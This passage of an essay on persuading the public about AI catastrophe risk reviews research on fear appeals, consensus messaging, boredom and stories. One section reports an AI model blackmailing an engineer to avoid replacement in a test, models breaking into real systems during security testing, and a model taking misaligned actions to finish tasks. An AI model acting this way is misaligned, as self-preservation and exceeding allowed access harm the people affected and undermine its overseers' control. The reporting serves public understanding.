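A campaign can't avoid repeating itself, but it can reduce how much the repetition alone sways people. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had less effect on how true a statement seemed in studies that asked people to judge its truth when they first saw it (0.10) than in studies that gave them an unrelated task (0.42). A speaker could likewise start by asking listeners how likely they think the claim is, and why. This protection seems to wear off after about two days.

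### Pointing to what AI systems have done

Unlike repeating the claim, a demonstration can provide new evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that policy circles often treat loss of control as close to science fiction. Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 make that view harder to hold.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The systems belonged to three organizations, according to the incident record in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

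These break-ins happened during a cybersecurity test, when a human mistake put real targets within the models' reach. They show that AI models can get into real organizations' computers when nobody intends it, and that a leading AI company can fail to contain them. They aren't evidence that the models had goals of their own or would have resisted shutdown.

Other evidence shows more about how AI systems pursue a task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had taken misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what its developers want, to complete difficult tasks. This supports the claim that harmful behavior can result from an ordinary assignment. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it did not believe that the model had the dangerous, coherent goals it would probably need to seek power over a long period.

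The best-known example is also the most like a film. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic set up in 2025, Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic now thinks the behavior came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behavior from newer models. Carla could fairly reply that the machine was copying her films. If so, the test is poor evidence that AI systems develop a drive to survive on their own. But it is still some evidence of danger, because a system that acts out a story can do real harm if it has access to real email accounts.

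*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language. It criticizes the AI studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and describing behavior in terms of what the system thinks or wants, though it doesn't dismiss the possibility that AI systems scheme. A control for the blackmail test might give the model the same secret but no reason to expect that it will be replaced. If the model still made threats, self-preservation could not be the whole explanation.

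More than 100 experts contributed to a broader assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, AI systems in February 2026 lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They have become considerably more capable since.

Demonstrations are therefore strong evidence against Carla's belief that such things happen only in films. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe will occur, because we would see break-ins and models misbehaving in tests even if people never lost control of AI.

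### Citing the experts

A claim may also seem less outlandish to people who learn that experts believe it. Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. According to the gateway belief model, most people underestimate this agreement, and correcting the mistake makes them more certain that climate change is real and more worried about it, which then increases their support for action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 1,104 people that found changes that fit this sequence. But the experiment randomized only who saw the message, not whose view of the consensus changed, so it is better evidence that the message raises people's estimates of the consensus than that higher estimates cause the other changes.

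Other people can also exploit the shortcut that the model describes. Simple messages raise people's estimates of scientific agreement, but skeptical videos and news reports that give skeptics disproportionate space lower them, according to *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*. Most of the research concerns climate change and uses the 97% figure, so the results may not apply to other subjects, a concern raised in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*.

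AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Campaigners and critics could each accurately quote a figure from this survey to support their side.

Expert opinion may still help people who think the idea is crazy. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero should probably raise it on learning that the median AI researcher says 5%. The same figure gives people with higher estimates a reason to lower them, which may be why the argument from expert opinion did so badly in the AI Impacts poll. An honest consensus message can bring people closer to the experts' estimates, but it is unlikely to increase concern in an audience that is already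 more worried than the experts.

### Making the risk feel close

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Attempts to reduce it have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behavior, but in one large comparison of climate messages, a message meant to reduce it strengthened belief the most.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to make an event feel less distant by having people write AI-assisted stories about it affecting their own lives. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to plan how the story might develop and to write an opening in which the event begins to affect that person. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

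The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. In both experiments, one comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

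| Subject | Outcome | Compared with a ready-made story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Feeling of closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Feeling of closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing the story made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They did not test this explanation directly, and the two experiments used different questions to measure attitudes.

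Familiarity mattered within the first experiment too. Among the 488 people who knew least about science funding, attitudes improved by 0.32 compared with the ready-made story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, while everyone else's attitudes barely changed. The satellite results showed a similar pattern, but the difference was statistically clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. At Harvard, too, the people who had heard least about AI risk beforehand changed their estimates most.

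Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test the method on AI catastrophe, and it may work less well there. People already know that medical appointments can be late and card payments can fail, so participants only had to imagine familiar troubles on a larger scale. Even so, implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite story, which one participant found "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the first experiment, the 14-month wait made the problem vivid for some people but gave others a specific claim to reject. Carla would probably reject a story in which an AI takes over her hospital's computers unless she first saw some reason to think it possible.

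A story that feels close can also make people less accurate. The experiments measured participants' attitudes immediately after they wrote, but not how likely they thought the events were. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personally relevant. One of their sample scenarios is a world in which gravity stops working. Someone who spent six minutes writing about it might picture it vividly but should still give it a probability of about zero.

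## What helps when the message is too frightening to accept?

A vivid story can make a distant danger feel close, but David already finds this one too close. He told himself the warning was exaggerated, and he now avoids headlines on the subject. If a communicator responds with something more frightening, David may just avoid that too.

### How people avoid bad news

Not everyone who skips an article about AI catastrophe is avoiding it. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) says that people actively avoid information only if they know it is available and would turn it down even if it were free. By that definition David was avoiding the paragraph, but Anna was not, because she thought it was one more article about AI at work.

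The simplest way to avoid a frightening message is not to look. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which more people paid to avoid a test result when the possible news was worse. Participants could find out whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. Of these, 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most of them thought was more serious.

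Fear is easy to overestimate as a cause, though. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23% of these, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they were afraid of it. The others had some other reason or didn't admit to being afraid.

People can also listen without paying much attention. In experiments from the 1960s, participants heard recorded speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than to hear one that supported it, while nonsmokers did the opposite.

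People who do receive the information can still demand more proof of it than they would of good news. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found fault with the study it disagreed with. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be slower to accept a study that contradicts it, so this need not be avoidance. David's remark about exaggeration counts as avoidance only if he would have accepted equally good evidence that AI was safe.

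People don't always resist bad news. In another experiment that Golman and colleagues review, participants read an estimate of how much the United States would warm by 2100, then a second estimate that was either higher or lower. People who doubted climate change lowered their estimates after good news and ignored bad news. But people who strongly believed in it changed their estimates more after bad news than after good news. An audience already alarmed about AI may likewise accept a frightening claim too easily.

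As a last resort, people forget the message. In one set of experiments, people read a moral code and then did a task on which they could cheat. Those who cheated remembered less of the code than those who didn't, even when the researchers paid them for remembering it accurately.

In one economic model in the review, beliefs themselves can make a person happy or miserable. The model predicts that the more serious a disease might be, the less willing people will be to seek a diagnosis, but that they will have no reason to avoid hearing about a disease they know doctors can cure. If that is right, David's reaction depends both on how bad the news is and on whether anyone has told him what can be done.

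### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte made this idea central to her extended parallel process model, which she introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The model is meant to explain why fear appeals, which are messages that try to scare people into acting, sometimes work and sometimes fail.

Suppose a homeowner gets a letter warning that a radioactive gas may be seeping into her basement. According to the model, she first judges the threat by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If she thinks the gas is harmless, or that the rock under her house is unlikely to produce it, she loses interest. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences* explains that people who judge a threat to be small ignore the warning and don't consider it further.

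If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers what she could do. This judgment of efficacy also has two parts. Response efficacy is her belief that a ventilation fan would remove the gas, and self-efficacy is her belief that she can afford one and get it installed. If she believes both, she buys the fan, a response Witte calls danger control.

If she thinks fans don't work, or that she could never afford one, she can't act on her fear. She may then throw away the next letter unopened or decide the inspectors are trying to drum up business. This is fear control, which makes her feel better but doesn't stop the gas from coming in. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists avoidance, rejecting the message and minimizing the threat among such reactions. In an example adapted from *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision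 making associated with texting while driving*, a driver who can't imagine leaving his phone alone might decide he can text safely.

The paragraph David read described a severe threat but nothing anyone could do about it, so the model predicts his reaction. It also predicts that a more frightening paragraph would not help unless it gave him a way to respond. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, therefore asks how scary a message should be to motivate people without frightening them unduly.

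The model can seem to explain any result after the fact, because researchers can attribute a message's success to high efficacy in the audience and its failure to low efficacy. To test it, they have to vary threat and efficacy separately and see what people do.

### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 61% of it. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small and warned against treating fear as a panacea, according to PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective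 at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015).

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had used much stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured what people did afterwards. Six studies qualified. The table compares the two analyses, with effects in standard deviations.

| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters and colleagues |
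|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| Outcome | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | Behavior only |
| Effect of fear with high efficacy or an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Effect of fear without it | 0.21 | No effect found |

Both analyses found that fear works better when people also believe they can do something about the threat, but they disagree about what happens when people lack that belief. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without a statement about efficacy still worked, though about half as well as those with one, and they identified no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Peters and colleagues concluded that communicators should use threats only after a pilot study has shown that their program raises efficacy.

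The teams may disagree partly because they defined low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum's team recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy, not whether the audience felt capable. Most people know how to wear a seatbelt, for example, without being told. The 154 samples without such a statement therefore probably included many people who already felt capable, which would make fear look more effective on its own than it is. On the other hand, six studies could easily miss a small effect.

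Results also vary widely between experiments. In one experiment in the larger analysis, with 555 people, a frightening message had an effect of 0.81 when it included an efficacy statement and almost none when it didn't. In another, with 1,540 people, a threat without an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.41. Some messages could still backfire on some people even if the average shows no backfire.

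Efficacy doesn't work without threat either. Peters and colleagues found that raising efficacy changed behavior when the threat was high, with an effect size of 0.71, but had no effect when the threat was low. A list of things to do about AI is therefore of little use to a listener who isn't worried about it.

It is hard to add efficacy to a message. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, which Witte published with Mike Allen in 2000, found that behavior changed most when strong fear appeals came with messages that conveyed high efficacy. But in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, advice on coping did not significantly increase people's intention to change their habits, though the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, an article written to raise efficacy made people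 more confident that they could follow the measures but no more convinced that the measures worked. A more threatening article in the same experiment did not strengthen people's intentions. It had barely made them feel more threatened, perhaps because the pandemic already had.

Making a message more frightening does not necessarily make it more persuasive. When Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the difference in effect was −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behavior, which did change when messages also stressed the audience's own risk. Extinction is already about as severe as a harm can be, so another paragraph on how terrible it would be will probably help less than one on the reader's own risk.

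Most of this evidence is about health. Only 13 of the samples concerned threats to the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24 (margin of error 0.02 to 0.45). Researchers measured the effect on the same day in about four in five of all the samples. The participants had also agreed to take part and were shown the message, so these experiments provide little evidence about people like David who see the headline and keep scrolling.

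An average could also hide opposite reactions to a dire warning about the climate or AI. Many people assume that people mostly get what they deserve. An AI catastrophe would kill children who had nothing to do with building AI, so someone who strongly believes the world is fair might find it easier to reject the warning than to give up that belief. Describing a realistic way to prevent the catastrophe might help, because the person could accept the danger without accepting that innocent people are bound to suffer. This is a reason to look at how different listeners respond, but it doesn't show that most dire messages fail.

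### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

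Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years. The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% chose the highest rating for existential risk, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

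The fearful article would have raised perceived risk even more if people had found it as credible as the others. Some readers may have decided, as David did, that the writer was exaggerating. Others may simply have noticed that the article was one-sided.

A hopeful article raised support for regulating AI at least as much as a frightening one. Johanna asked whether people would support a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear.

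The study does suggest why a hopeful article might work. People who read the article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which seems to explain at least part of its effect. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have been responsible, and people who felt more fear supported regulation more. This fits Witte's model fairly well, since people were readiest to support a response when they were worried and thought it would work.

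The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Support for a pause was higher among people who felt more fearful and lower among those who felt more hopeful. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. If fear alone mainly made people avoid the subject, the fearful article should have lowered these intentions.

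A commenter on the results pointed out that only one article represented each emotion. The hopeful article differed in its facts as well as its tone, so the facts may have caused its effect. Participants were randomly assigned to articles, but not to feeling afraid or thinking regulation would be effective, so the explanations for the differences between groups are less certain than the differences themselves. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to interpret the results with some caution. Participants also answered immediately after reading, and it is easier to state an intention than to act on it.

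The experiment also can't show which article made people's beliefs more accurate. A rating of "extremely low" isn't obviously a mistake, since the skeptical forecasters in the eight-week collaboration ended with a median forecast of 0.12%.

### Reminders of death

Some communicators think that any message about extinction backfires. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such messages remind people of their own death, which makes them defensive. The argument is based on terror management theory, according to which people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their self-esteem and view of the world. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then leads them to dismiss the message.

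Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals in general. The theory holds that people first push away thoughts of dying and only later respond more constructively, so messages that mention death should work better after a delay. In 89 of the 248 samples, the message contained the word "death". The researchers concluded that the evidence did not support this prediction or the others.

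Their test may have been too strict. They treated two averages as the same whenever their margins of error overlapped, but averages can differ significantly even when the margins overlap a little. When effects were measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 (margin of error 0.04 to 0.27), while those that didn't had an effect of 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. After more than two weeks, the effects were 0.35 and 0.46, a difference too small to mean much.

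This pattern roughly fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it. With this many comparisons, one or two may look striking by chance, and messages that mention death may differ from the others in many other ways. Even on the same day, the messages that mention death moved people in the intended direction on average, so a reminder of death may weaken a message without making it ineffective.

Messages may have done worse when they mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a tan. The average effect of these messages was −0.11, though the margin of error ran from −0.41 to 0.18. Most people who hear about AI catastrophe aren't in this position, but an engineer who is proud of building AI systems might be.

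Evidence about AI itself gives little sign that extinction messages generally backfire. The fearful article in Johanna's experiment raised perceived risk. The Harvard audience also raised its estimates after hearing a co-author of the book whose title is the slogan, though those people had chosen to attend. Trippenbach and colleagues note that years of warnings had not led to mass mobilization, and existential risk came last in their test of messages. But people may fail to act because they are bored, unconvinced or busy, so neither finding shows that fear of death was the cause.

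### What can one person do about AI?

The usual way to add efficacy to a message is to tell people how to protect themselves, such as telling the homeowner to buy a fan. This doesn't work for AI catastrophe because she can't buy anything that will protect her from it. Governments and companies would have to reduce the risk.

A person can still take part in collective action, but this makes efficacy more complicated. David might believe that a law on AI testing would reduce the danger, and that he can write to his representative about it. He might still doubt that enough other people will write, or that his own letter will matter. Suppose 100,000 letters would raise the chance that the law passes from 10% to 30%. On average, each letter would add 0.0002 percentage points, or two chances in a million. It would therefore be false to tell David that his letter will make a big difference, even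 though the whole campaign could.

The experiment with the three articles gives some reason to think that a group's achievements can make an individual feel less helpless, since people who thought regulation would work were more willing to support it. But they only had to answer a survey question. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). Asking people to write a single letter may therefore be more realistic than asking them to join a campaign for years.

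Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. This shows that organized groups sometimes succeed, but to estimate the odds, David would also need to know how many groups failed.

A message for him might look like this, if a legislature were considering such a law.

> Some researchers think AI systems could escape human control and cause our extinction, while others think this is very unlikely. A bill in the legislature would require independent tests before a company releases a powerful system. The tests would probably miss some dangers, and the bill may not pass. Its sponsor has asked constituents to send their views, which takes about ten minutes.

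This gives David something to do without promising that it will work. He may still find it frightening. A more comforting version could say that experts have the problem under control, but if that were false, it would reduce his fear by misinforming him.

Reassurance can distort an estimate of risk because the total depends partly on what people will do about it:

P(catastrophe) = P(law) × P(catastrophe given law) + P(no law) × P(catastrophe given no law)

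Suppose David puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with the law and 20% without it, and gives the law a 30% chance of passing. His overall estimate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. If an upbeat campaigner convinces him that the law is 90% likely to pass, his estimate drops to 11%, although he has learned nothing new about AI. If the law were that likely to pass, the lower figure would be correct. Growing public attention to AI similarly lowered the estimates of three of the concerned forecasters in the eight-week collaboration.

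A communicator can check for this distortion by asking listeners for the probability of catastrophe if the law passes and the probability if it doesn't. News about whether the law will pass should change neither estimate. If a hopeful message lowers the second estimate, listeners have probably treated the chance of a remedy as evidence that the danger was smaller to begin with.

Sometimes avoiding the subject is reasonable. Golman and colleagues note that people at risk of a genetic disease may live happily until symptoms or test results force them to face it. If David can't do anything about AI, he may lose sleep by reading more and gain nothing. The harm is greater if everyone reasons this way, because legislators will then hear only from people who can bear to think about the subject. But David can decline to read about a risk without deciding that it is small. He can tell himself "I'd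 rather not think about it" instead of "these people always exaggerate," which would lower his estimate of the risk without evidence.

### Self-affirmation

Another remedy, self-affirmation, tries to make people less defensive before they hear the bad news by having them reflect on something they value, such as their friendships or their faith. The idea is that people who feel secure about who they are can admit an unwelcome fact more easily. A smoker who has just thought about what makes him a good father may have less need to deny that he is harming himself.

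*Leveraging Self-Affirmation to Improve Behavior Change* describes the usual procedure, in which people do a self-affirmation exercise and then read threatening health information. It also describes an earlier study that combined self-affirmation with Witte's model and found that it helped explain people's intentions to eat more fruit and vegetables. That study did not examine what people ate afterwards, so it is weak evidence for using the exercise on a subject like AI.

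The remedy may also suit David less well than it suits the smoker. David is afraid for his children rather than ashamed of something he has done, and an exercise that made him think about his family might frighten him more. It seems better suited to the engineer who is proud of building AI systems, because accepting the argument could mean accepting that the work is dangerous. In principle, someone who feels less defensive should also find it easier to consider objections to the argument, so the exercise could help people judge the risk without pushing their estimates up or down. It would be practical in a workshop or classroom, but not for someone who scrolls past the headline without reading further.

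## What helps when the audience is bored?

Anna, the nurse who stopped reading at the word "warehouses", doesn't know what the warning was about. She therefore has no mistaken belief about AI catastrophe to correct and, unlike someone who scrolls past because the warning frightens them, no fear to calm. A clearer or gentler paragraph will help her only if it also keeps her reading.

### What boredom is

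*The Unengaged Mind*, a synthesis of psychological theories, defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." Bored people can't keep their attention on anything satisfying, they notice this, and they blame their surroundings. By that definition Anna was hardly bored, because she turned the page before boredom set in, so the remedy for her is a better opening. A student in a compulsory lecture on AI risk can't leave and may be bored for an hour, so the lecture itself needs to be better.

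According to *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), people get bored when a task demands too much or too little of their attention, or when it doesn't serve any goal they care about. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, each cause predicted boredom separately, and people were most bored when both were present. In a simulated air-traffic-control task, people were bored when they found the work too easy or too hard.

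Readers who find an argument too complex can therefore end up bored by it. Ben read the paragraph twice, but after ten more like it he might have given up and called the subject dull. Simpler writing would help him, but it would further bore a reader who already knew the argument and do nothing for one who saw no point in knowing it.

Getting a bored person's attention for a moment is easy. When researchers had people watch the same 85-second tennis clip for an hour, more than nine in ten chose to give themselves electric shocks, 22 on average. A startling headline about extinction may also be a welcome interruption, but the reader still has to stay interested through four steps of argument.

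### Why people stop listening

*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a former teacher who now writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls apathy the main enemy. It applies the word to people who are indifferent to whether AI goes well, people who tell themselves that nothing can be done, and people who imagine that some responsible adults will take care of it. Only the first group is indifferent, and livelier writing wouldn't change what the other two believe. People who think nothing can be done lack a sense of efficacy, and people who trust the adults have a belief about institutions that might be correct.

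Other people once cared but have heard too many warnings. Psychologists call this message fatigue, which *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* describes as exhaustion and boredom with messages that seem redundant. In research on anti-obesity messages, people who were already tired of the subject paid less attention to a new message and argued against it more. Fatigue may not be the cause, since people who never liked the advice could be more likely to say they are tired of it.

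Nobody knows how many warnings are too many. Skurka and Keating (2024) note in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* that theories of repetition have largely failed to specify how negative reactions develop. The number may also differ between groups. In *Cough and sneeze into your elbow*, a field study of messages about respiratory viruses, men's intention to comply was highest after one or two exposures, while women's was higher after more. The researchers interpret this difference cautiously.

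Repetition makes a statement seem truer, but it can also bore people. Someone who has seen "AI could end humanity" twenty times may find it more believable and still skip the article that explains why. New evidence is a better remedy than new wording, because it gives a bored reader something they haven't heard before.

Anna may care about the future and be new to the subject, but an example set in a warehouse has nothing to do with her. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an AI takeover gives most people nothing to relate to. A writer could set the example instead in a hospital that lets an AI system run its staffing for weeks. The argument would stay the same, and Anna would probably read further. Stories written with AI can go further by tailoring the example to each reader.

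A personal stake isn't always necessary, though. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of that research's four co-authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. One group, which it calls World Guardians, feel that their own jobs are fairly safe from AI but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They might find an article about those generations more interesting than one about their own jobs.

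### How public attention fades

Whole societies lose interest too, through what the economist Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts and interest groups notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem. Next they realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened or get bored. Finally the issue gets only occasional attention, although the laws and agencies created during the enthusiasm may survive.

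Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if many people benefited from its causes, and if it was no longer exciting. AI catastrophe fits the first two conditions well, since nobody has suffered from one and many people use AI every day. Search data collected by Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest a series of short alarms. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, but hardly rose in response to the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. However, search volume is volatile, and people may stop looking something up because they already know about it.

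If Downs is right, a campaign has a short time to get something lasting done. But his cycle describes a few American issues and isn't a law. He doesn't say how long each stage takes, and worry about the climate has lasted for decades.

Interest may also fade because people have a "finite pool of worry", a hypothesis the psychologist Elke Weber applied to climate change. It holds that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, found support for this in the recession that began in 2008, when concern about the climate fell as unemployment rose.

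The finite pool of worry hypothesis mostly failed a harder test during the coronavirus pandemic. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change while they were occupied with the pandemic, as predicted, but those who worried more about one did not worry less about the other.

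This helps explain why so many Americans say AI could threaten human survival and so few call it a top issue. A poll that asks for two top issues creates a finite pool, because AI can enter a voter's top two only if another issue leaves, even if the voter is as worried about that issue as before. Repeating that the danger is real may therefore not raise its rank.

### Does a yes-or-no chart inform or exaggerate?

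Slow change is dull to look at. A chart of winter temperatures shows a jagged line drifting upwards, and a viewer can easily conclude that not much is happening. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tried a chart that shows only whether a lake froze each winter.

Researchers randomly assigned people to see either a place's temperatures or a yes-or-no record of freezing there, with the same underlying trend, and asked how much climate change had affected the place. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the freezing record perceived a larger impact, by 0.40 standard deviations. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that this was because the freezing record created an illusion of a sudden shift, as if the climate had been normal until a particular year.

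A calculation shows how a steady trend can look like a sudden change. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0 °C, and this temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C.

| Typical winter temperature | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|
| −2 °C | 91% |
| −1 °C | 75% |
| 0 °C | 50% |
| +1 °C | 25% |

The chance of ice falls fairly evenly as the winters get warmer, with no single year when everything changed. But a viewer may look for one, because the chart shows a row of frozen winters at one end and a row of mostly unfrozen ones at the other.

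The freezing record correctly shows that the town has lost most of its frozen winters, and a temperature chart hides how much that matters to anyone who skates or fishes there. But the freezing record also makes the warming look more sudden than it was. The experiments can't show which group judged the impact more accurately, because there is no correct answer to how much a lake matters. A communicator who wants to be both vivid and accurate could show both charts and say that the warming was gradual.

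Charts of AI progress raise the same problem. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and an AI system fails if it gets any of them wrong. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 99%, it completes the task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A chart of completed tasks would show a sudden leap, while a chart of reliability per step would show a rise of nine percentage points. The leap matters to an employer, because an unfinished task is worth little, but it doesn't show that the underlying technology suddenly changed.

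### Stories and jokes

A story can hold the attention of someone who wouldn't read an argument. Psychologists call deep absorption in a story "transportation". In *The role of transportation in the persuasiveness of public narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for example about how closely psychiatric patients should be supervised. More absorbed readers also found fewer parts of the text that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference.

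*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined many experiments on stories and found small average effects, with correlations of about 0.17 for beliefs and 0.23 for behavior. It is less clear whether a story persuades better than a plain argument. Across research on message design, the typical difference between two forms of a message is about 0.10, and the form that persuades better on average often does worse in a particular case.

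Absorbed readers are less likely to argue with what they read. That helps a communicator who wants agreement, but it also makes readers more likely to accept a false claim. One fictional murder at a mall is not evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are, yet the most absorbed readers drew a conclusion about them from the story.

Stories also need details, and each detail makes the events less probable. If there is a 5% chance that an AI system escapes its operators, and a 10% chance that an escaped system would pay for its computers by emptying bank accounts, the whole story has a 0.5% chance of coming true. Some readers may still find it more believable than the bare claim that an AI could escape, because they can picture it. Others will decide that banks are too well protected and dismiss the whole argument, even though it doesn't depend on banks. A writer can reduce both problems,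 in stories and in parables about AI, by telling the reader which parts the argument needs.

Humour is another way to get attention. Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, showed young adults short videos of a weatherman talking about climate change, including a funny version and a frightening one. The frightening version raised perceived risk and intentions to take part in climate activism. The funny version raised intentions mainly among the youngest viewers, aged 18 to 24, and did not make climate change seem riskier.

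If boredom was the obstacle for those younger viewers, the joke may have removed it without giving them any new reason to worry. That could help an audience that already believes in the danger but has stopped paying attention, though it is less useful for people who have never heard the argument. *All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) describes a further risk of jokes. People who heard comic monologues on social issues liked the speaker and argued less with the message, but they also tended to discount it as only a joke. Someone who already thinks AI catastrophe is fiction might take a funny video as a sign that its makers agree.

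### Eighteen messages about AI

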